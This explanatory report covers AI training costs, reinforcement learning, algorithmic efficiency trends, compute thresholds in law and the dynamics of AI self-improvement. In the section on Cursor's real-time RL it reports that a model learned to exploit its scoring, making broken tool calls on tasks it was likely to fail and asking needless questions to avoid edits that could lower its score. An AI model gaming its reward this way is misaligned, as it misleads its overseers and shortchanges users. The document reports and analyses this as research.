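The Chinese developer Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, which a new US rule restricts. By the duration formula, halving a developer's chips doubles the time needed for any fixed amount of calculation, in experiments as well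 as in the final run. One would therefore expect the gap to double if Moonshot lost about half its computing power and chips were what held it back.

This delay is forecast rather than measured, and the effect of chips may be hard to separate from other causes. Z.ai's flagship model was already late before the US rule could have had much effect. One person familiar with its schedule attributed this partly to American companies' growing success in preventing distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). The same person said the chip restrictions could now push the release into 2027.

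## How much can a model be improved without training it again from the start?

The short gaps between releases in late 2026 suggest that developers can improve a model a good deal without another full pretraining run. The quickest methods change only the prompt, the tools or the time the model has to think before answering, though longer thinking makes each use more expensive. Slower methods change the weights, starting from either a base model, which has only been through pretraining, or a later version of it.

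### Fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, as pretraining does, but uses far fewer tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). Fine-tuning it on a large set of ten billion tokens would take less than 0.1% of the computation that pretraining took.

The harder problem is memory, because the training program has to store several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Low-rank adapters avoid most of this. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of the network is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16,777,216 in all. The developer trains two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The product has the full 4,096 by 4,096 shape, but the number of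 weights to train is only:

(4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536

The adapter contains 0.4% as many numbers as the original grid. Its rank, which is 8 here, limits how complicated a correction it can make. Training it reduces the computation by only about a third, because the program still has to run every example through the whole network and trace the error back. The finished adapter is a small file that a developer can attach or remove in seconds.

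Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the training examples don't cover. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model with 12 billion weights on 40,000 worked maths solutions, and it got worse on all their tests outside maths. A Qwen model trained on the same solutions declined less, probably because a larger Qwen model had written them.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can be very cheap. After building its reasoning model, R1, DeepSeek trained six smaller open models on 800,000 examples, going through the set two or three times. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-weight model took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 512 chips can do that in under three hours, for less than $3,000.

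Distillation helps a developer catch up or make a cheaper model, but it needs a better teacher. The teacher can be the same model with more information. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes doing this with Composer, the company's programming model. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserted a hint listing the real tools and recorded how the model's choices changed. It then trained the model to make those choices without the hint.

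### Why reinforcement learning costs so much

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, but the model has to produce its own training material. DeepSeek described the process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using R1-Zero, an experimental version that skipped fine-tuning altogether. For each adjustment of the weights, the program took 32 questions with known answers and had the model attempt each one 16 times. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in the run to 65,536. A simple rule checked each final answer, and the program compared each attempt's score with the average for the same question:

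advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 adjustments, using 5.3 million attempts.

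Writing all those attempts is slow. In pretraining the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. A model writing an answer must finish each token before starting the next, and the chips are idle much of the time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the run used less than 0.4% as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining but nearly 4% as much chip time.

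Each attempt also yields little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model in pretraining can gain about three bits from each token. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning whether an attempt succeeded therefore gives at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits when the success rate is 1%. So 10,000 tokens of pretraining can supply about 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token attempt can supply at most one. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times wider.

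These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a proof worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. But a single score leaves it unclear which of many thousands of tokens contributed to the result. Cursor used its hints partly for this reason, since one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final score.

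DeepSeek's published costs show how cheap reinforcement learning still was at the start of 2025:

| Training job | Chips | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the base | 2,048 | 55 days | $5.6 million |
| R1-Zero | 512 | 198 hours | $202,000 |
| R1 | 512 | about 80 hours | $82,000 |
| Distillation into 32 billion weights (estimate above) | 512 | under 3 hours | under $3,000 |

Creating examples for fine-tuning cost another $10,000, bringing the total for R1 to $294,000, excluding earlier trials on a smaller model. DeepSeek's training raised R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a hard American school maths competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% in just over eight days.

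### From a small extra to most of the compute

Reinforcement learning soon became more than a small part of training. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, the company's first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Toby Ord points out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that a chart at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested the model's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining.

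At that scale, reinforcement learning takes weeks. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 comes to 51 days on 200,000 chips, so half of the work would have taken more than three weeks.

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went further still. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, instead of pretraining its own. Cursor says its additional training accounted for 85% of the total compute, which would be almost six times as much as was used to train the base model. That additional training included some further pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning.

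### What more reinforcement learning buys

The largest open study of the returns is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on maths problems and a model with 8 billion weights. Scores followed an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 21%, its ceiling is 61% and B is 1. At C_mid it scores 41%. Ten times as much compute brings it to about 57%, and a hundred times as much to just under 61%. A developer who sees the early part of such a curve can predict the rest fairly well. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours and used it to predict the second half.

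The ceiling depends on the method as well as the model. One change, using more precise numbers in the network's last layer, raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in small runs had lower ceilings, so an AI trying to improve reinforcement learning could not always trust quick tests.

Ord was pessimistic about the returns from reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more thinking per question raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, whereas 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from only about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as that between GPT generations, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a million times more. Early gains had needed little extra compute only because reinforcement learning started from almost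 none, and Ord expected such gains to end after perhaps one more tenfold increase.

The low information per attempt can't by itself explain such a shallow slope. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, the curve would move to the right but stay just as steep. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and that the chart has few data points. It cites Khatri and colleagues, whose best method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one, though at a much smaller scale.

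Composer 2.5 gives some support to the more optimistic view. It came out only two months after Composer 2, on the same base model, and scored 6 to 11 percentage points higher on three programming benchmarks. Cursor had used 25 times as many artificial tasks, such as rebuilding a feature deleted from a working program. But the base model, Kimi K2.5, uses only 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for each token, so multiplying its training compute is much cheaper than it would be for the largest models, where Ord's point about cost still applies.

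### New weights every five hours

The shortest published cycle is also Cursor's, at about five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer on the reactions of real users. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens of live use, turns the users' responses into scores, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it if nothing important has got worse.

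In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. These modest gains are useful in a product, but they are far smaller than the improvement R1-Zero made in eight days.

The model also learned to exploit the scoring. At first Cursor discarded attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking users questions to avoid risky edits, because code it hadn't written could not lower its score. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring. A longer delay between updates would have given its staff more time to catch such behavior before it reached users.

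Cursor's method still collects feedback from many people and produces one new model for all of them. A more ambitious aim is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its own experience after release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios in January 2026 that Google was exploring it (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*).

A model can use a correction that appears earlier in a conversation, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the improvement is lost once the correction is gone. Writing each lesson into the weights would make it last, but a later lesson may overwrite an earlier one. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) sets out a simple test for this, which is to train 20 facts into a model one at a time and check after each whether the earlier ones still work. Developers can also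 keep notes outside the model. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can improve how a model uses such notes, so changing the weights and keeping notes may work best together.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is the loss of certification, which may hold it back more than computing time does. Safety reviews and test results apply to one exact set of weights, so every update makes them out of date. A developer that changes the weights several times a day either repeats the tests each time, as Cursor does with its own tests, or uses a model that nobody has checked.

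### Does post-training add anything new?

Many researchers think post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. If so, each base model limits how much post-training can achieve, and a self-improving AI would eventually need a new base model.

Researchers usually test whether a base model can already solve a problem by giving it many attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. Training that raises the 2% to 50% makes the model far more useful, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally.

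Several results fit this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Without that training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Cheng and colleagues often found that training raised the score on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. The trained model used fewer approaches to each problem.

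R1-Zero's training suggests the same. Right-or-wrong scores for 5.3 million attempts hold at most 5.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. That seems too little information for a model to learn mathematics from nothing, but it could well be enough for the model to learn which of its existing habits to rely on.

But training sometimes does widen the range of problems a model can solve. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, Cheng and colleagues' maths training raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also found that Composer's average result and its best result out of several attempts rose together.

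Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) also report an expansion in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the first. Out of 100 questions, the trained model could solve five that the base model could not solve in 64 attempts, but it could no longer solve one that the base model could. On maths problems, where the training should have made no difference, it gained three and lost three, so chance could explain much of the two-search result. Fine-tuning on expert examples did worse on the two-search questions, gaining three and losing seven.

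Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a model to "already have" an ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that standard reinforcement learning can't produce an answer that has zero probability under the base model. That rules out almost nothing, because a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, including the proof of a theorem nobody has proved. But a model that produces an answer once in a million attempts doesn't have the ability in any practical sense, especially if nobody can pick that answer out from the others.

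Rare successes matter because they determine what the model can learn next. With a 1% chance of success, all 16 attempts at a question fail about 85% of the time. At 20%, they all fail about 3% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies these all-failed questions as the reason standard training stays within what the base model can already do, and proposes training on tasks in a planned order. Practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones until the model can learn from those too. Cursor similarly selected and created harder tasks as Composer 2.5 improved.

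Better reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. The base model may have been able to do every step but failed too often to be given the whole task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

The gains can also be large. *ImportAI 449* describes a benchmark on which base models averaged 7.5%, while the versions their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. Some of that gain comes from learning to answer in the required format. Still, calling it "elicitation" doesn't make it small, or any less useful to an AI that could produce it in its successor.

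### What still needed a new base

Between late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and early 2026, much of the progress came from post-training. Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute the major gains of the preceding months to the growth of reinforcement learning. On three of the four measures it examined, Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. It can't fully separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer thinking, which the training made useful and which spread at the same time.

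OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 in less than a year. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, none of them had a fully retrained base, though some outside observers suspect that GPT-5.2 did. If The Next Web is right, OpenAI improved its models several times in the roughly 14 months between new bases, from February 2025 to April 2026.

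This was partly a choice about how to use scarce chips. Pretraining still worked, but, as Transformer reports, the economics favoured other uses.

Training a new base model seems to matter most for improving performance across a wide range of tasks. Pretraining covers almost everything people write about, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on the tasks a developer chooses. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration supports this. It uses unusual machine-learning tasks that developers had not been training for, and allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

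A better base model also makes later training more productive. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also did better after reinforcement learning.

Composer 2.5, made with only post-training and some extra pretraining on an open base, Kimi K2.5, roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on three programming benchmarks. GPT-5.5, which has a new base, was well ahead on Terminal-Bench, at 82.7% against 69.3%, but slightly behind on another of the three. Cursor has nevertheless decided to move away from Kimi K2.5 and is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

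## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

A developer can usually match last year's model with less compute this year, because methods and data have improved. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If one model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a newer method produces an equally capable one with 10^24, efficiency has tripled. The developer could instead use the full 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the newer method and get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 9 × 10^24. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date.

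### How researchers measure efficiency

The simplest approach is to pick a test score and track how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it fell over time. The data are thin, because companies often don't disclose their training compute and most tests become too easy within a few years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

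Another approach fits a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted standard texts. They started from a known relationship between a model's prediction error, its size and its training data:

error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. More weights or more data reduce the error, with diminishing returns. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let N and D count for more in newer models, by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. If a 2022 model predicts text better than its size and data can explain, they attribute the difference to better methods. They use the fitted growth rate to calculate how much less compute would reach the same error a year later.

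They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If we round this to eight months, a 100-day training run would take 50 days eight months later, 25 days after sixteen months and 12.5 days after two years, on the same chips. After two years, the run would take about 2.5 days at the short end of the interval and 31 days at the long end.

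The formula assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given time. But some companies have better methods than others, and if those companies also have the most compute, the fit can't separate the two advantages. Anson Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's overview, accepts that this could be a serious flaw. One critic calculates that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

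### Newer estimates

Most later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Their main method gave a sixfold fall in compute per year, and two alternatives gave 10-fold and 20-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, published another estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several capability levels, it fitted a line through the training runs that set new lows for compute. The weighted average of the slopes was a 60-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

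In February 2026 Ho's best guess was about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2-fold and 50-fold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of two- to sixfold. The differences look dramatic when applied to the 100-day run:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | The 100-day run two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 14 days |
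| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2.8 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026, low end | 2-fold | 25 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | 10-fold | 1 day |
| Epoch AI, 2026, high end | 50-fold | 1 hour |
| MIRI, 2025, weighted average | 60-fold | 40 minutes |

Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the compute that went into a distilled model's teacher. Researchers usually leave it out, which makes distilled models look very efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the training compute. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so the high catch-up rates matter for a small project trying to match last year's best model, but much less for an AI trying to build a successor better than itself.

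A several-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability seems well supported, because quite different approaches agree on it, but any more exact number is a guess. Epoch AI also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later open model that OpenAI trained with about the same compute. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the difference implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

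### Gains that grow with scale

If the compute needed for a given capability fell 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That would be odd, because the two networks have fairly similar designs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind such figures. They trained small networks, swapped out one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error. Most components made a difference of less than twofold. Together, the changes they tested made a 7.9-fold difference, less than the 21.7-fold they would get by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, the total for small networks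 stayed below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 estimate implied about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

Two changes accounted for most of the gap, because their benefit grew with the size of the training run. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes tokens one at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the benefit of both to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that size, the total gain was 3,360-fold, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

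Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates scale dependence with an invented method that is worth a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the benefit by the same amount, that amount is about 1.9, and the method is worth a factor of about 45 at 10^20 FLOP.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights. Scale also can't explain all the progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Ho thinks better data more likely explains recent progress of that kind.

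In an experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han found that data mattered more than network design. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The newest data and recipe together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything.

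### What this means for a small, hidden project

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small developers have. At 10^16 FLOP, the improvements they studied may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade. Small projects would also struggle to discover the most valuable methods, because a method that helps only in large runs looks unimpressive in small ones.

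Small projects can still copy a method once somebody publishes it, and anyone who uses it then needs much less compute to train an advanced capability. In Forethought's example, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP with the old method takes 10^22 with the new one. Scale-dependence therefore gives less protection against small projects than it first seems to.

It is a better reason to doubt that the compute needed for today's best models will keep falling at the historical rate. Developers get the saving from a scale-dependent method when they adopt it. After that, the measured gain over the old method appears to grow every year as training runs get larger, even without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by 63% a year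 as developers scale them up, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A small project that hopes to reproduce today's best models in a few years is relying on improvements to today's methods, and the gain over LSTMs is poor evidence of how quickly those will come.

A hidden project may also lack improvements that already exist. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for a given capability differed by a factor of up to 61 between developers, partly because companies keep some methods to themselves. Without those methods, the project might need far more compute than the general trend suggests.

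### Training, running and the frontier

The falling price of using AI is a separate trend from the cost of training, though people often cite it as evidence that training is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests with existing models, which fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

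Some of that fall does not come from better algorithms. In summer 2026 OpenAI cut the price of an existing model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That fivefold drop required no new training. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level was new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price of open models about 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

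The price of running a model can fall because training compute rises. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, so that it matches a larger one and costs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that cutting the running cost tenfold this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on which prices are counted. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked posted prices for 3,208 models, rather than only the cheapest at each score, and found that prices roughly halved each year after adjustment for quality. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

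Different trends can also have similar rates by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but one measures the efficiency of training and another the efficiency of running a finished model.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the most capable models have become more expensive even as the cost of any fixed capability has fallen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency into a single measure, effective compute. Each year, chips improve about 1.5-fold per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies to growth of about 11-fold a year.

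### Old capabilities spread while the frontier moves

Efficiency gains let more actors reach existing capabilities. They also let the largest developers reach new ones, usually before anyone else, because those developers can apply the same gains to far more chips.

Suppose a small project has a thousandth of a leading developer's training compute and never gets any more. With equally good methods, it can match today's frontier in about 6.3 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or in three years if it improves tenfold a year. In those three years, the leader's compute would grow 125-fold at the current rate. The small project could then do everything today's best models can, but the leader's advantage in effective compute would have grown from 1,000-fold to 125,000-fold.

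If one of those abilities is dangerous, the growing lead doesn't remove the danger, because the compute needed for that ability falls even while frontier runs get larger. A leading developer might use its stronger system to defend against a weaker one, but how well that would work can't be judged from a compute estimate.

Many small actors can download a model instead of training one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A project that fine-tunes such a model starts close to the frontier without repeating the pretraining.

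The argument from retraining therefore gets weaker over time for any fixed capability. Training a new frontier model may still take months, because developers use their efficiency gains to build more capable models. But retraining a system to the frontier level of two or three years earlier may take days, and could take even less time if AI systems begin to find efficiency gains faster than people do.

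### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of FLOP. The EU's AI Act is the most concrete example, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Such a threshold is easy to state and applies before anyone has tested the model. It should also catch most capabilities when they first appear, since the first model to have them will probably come from one of the largest runs.

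If a dangerous capability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP, a law covering runs above 10^25 FLOP would apply to that run. But developers could reach the same capability below the threshold after about 2.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or after one year if it falls tenfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold.

Meanwhile, growing compute budgets push more ordinary models above any fixed compute threshold. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10^25 FLOP as the frontier and 10^26 as beyond it. Four months later, xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A government that lowers its threshold to account for efficiency gains would cover even more of these models, most of which are probably harmless.

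Regulators could set the limit in effective compute instead, so that a FLOP counts for more as methods improve. They would then have to agree on a rate of improvement. Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year compounds to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold over three years. If the gains also depend on scale, no single conversion factor is right for both small and large runs.

Thresholds on training compute also don't account for what happens after training. *Beyond Training* found that none of the existing rules it examined sets requirements based on the compute used to run a model, even though letting a model think longer can make it more capable without changing its weights. It recommends using thresholds to identify models for closer scrutiny and relying on other rules after training.

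Even a well-chosen threshold works only if someone can detect the training run. *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous training could move to small, unmonitored clusters, and that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough. A chip with a top speed of 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Grok 4's training took about 400,000 times as much. Efficiency gains would close that gap in about twelve years if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, or in under six if they cut it tenfold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cautioned against extrapolating this far, because they found no compelling evidence that extremely small models could ever match much larger ones.

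## Does retraining time prevent runaway self-improvement or only slow it?

Every training run delays self-improvement, because an AI that finds a better training method gains nothing from it until somebody trains a new model. Whether this delay can prevent runaway progress depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how quickly the rounds get shorter. Researchers have studied both factors with mathematical models simple enough to work through by hand.

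### A growth equation with three outcomes

Most of these models use some version of one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Suppose AI capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^r, where k sets the overall speed and r describes how much faster a better system improves. If r is 1, doubling A doubles its growth rate, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

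| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | never |
| 1 | the same | never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 7.7 months |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 2 months |

Mathematicians call the point where a curve rises to infinity a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability in reality. An exponential curve can describe a population's early growth well even though overcrowding will eventually stop that growth. Similarly, an equation with r above 1 might describe AI progress over a very large range before some limit slows it.

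### Where r comes from

The usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their output when they duplicate each other's work. β is above zero because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, progress in this model is slower than exponential.

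That changes if AI systems do the research. Labour is then the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them, or L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is the r of the growth equation. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and progress slows down.

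*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses research papers to illustrate how the pace of progress depends on how much harder each doubling of AI software efficiency gets. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling needs two papers, so it takes two months. The same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling needs three papers, they finish it in 1.5 months. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the whole series adds up to eight months. But if every doubling needs three times as many, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

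Eth and Davidson estimated from past research how many times software doubled each time total research effort doubled. This figure exceeds 1 exactly when r does. Their central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. After allowing for other kinds of improvement, they guessed 1 to 4, then lowered this to 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the supply of chips stays fixed. The evidence slightly favours acceleration but doesn't settle the matter.

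*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) sets λ − β to 0.39, which makes r 1.39. At that value, software has to double about 8.5 times before its growth rate rises tenfold. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, the first nine doublings take about 17 months.

In these models, A usually stands for efficiency, so growth in A means more AI researchers running on the same chips, each about as intelligent as before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But that usually requires retraining, and none of the equations so far has a term for how long retraining takes.

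### Five doublings become six

In a March 2025 Forethought note on retraining, Tom Davidson estimates how many times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. The median estimate without retraining is about five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the growth equation this number is 1 ÷ (r − 1), so five doublings correspond to an r of 1.2.

Suppose a developer spends nine months on research and then three months training the next model, so each cycle takes twelve months. After five software doublings, the research takes 4.5 months. If training still takes three, the cycle takes 7.5 months, and the pace has not quite doubled. The developer waits for one more doubling in training efficiency and uses it to train an equally good model with half the compute. The run now takes 1.5 months and the cycle six. The pace has doubled after six doublings instead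 of five, because the developer used one to shorten the run rather than to make the AI smarter.

By this reasoning, retraining adds one to the number of doublings needed to double the pace of progress, which lowers r from 1.2 to about 1.17. It can't bring r down to 1, because the number of doublings needed is still finite. In Davidson's median case, acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is much larger in the most extreme scenarios. If one doubling would have doubled the pace without retraining, two are needed with it, and r drops from 2 to 1.5.

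The argument depends on developers being able to halve training time repeatedly. Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't divide the work among enough chips. The calculation also treats research and training as separate steps, although they overlap in practice.

### Sixteen months instead of five

Davidson also built two spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without. Both begin just after a developer has used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can do all AI research by itself. Software efficiency at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times today's pace.

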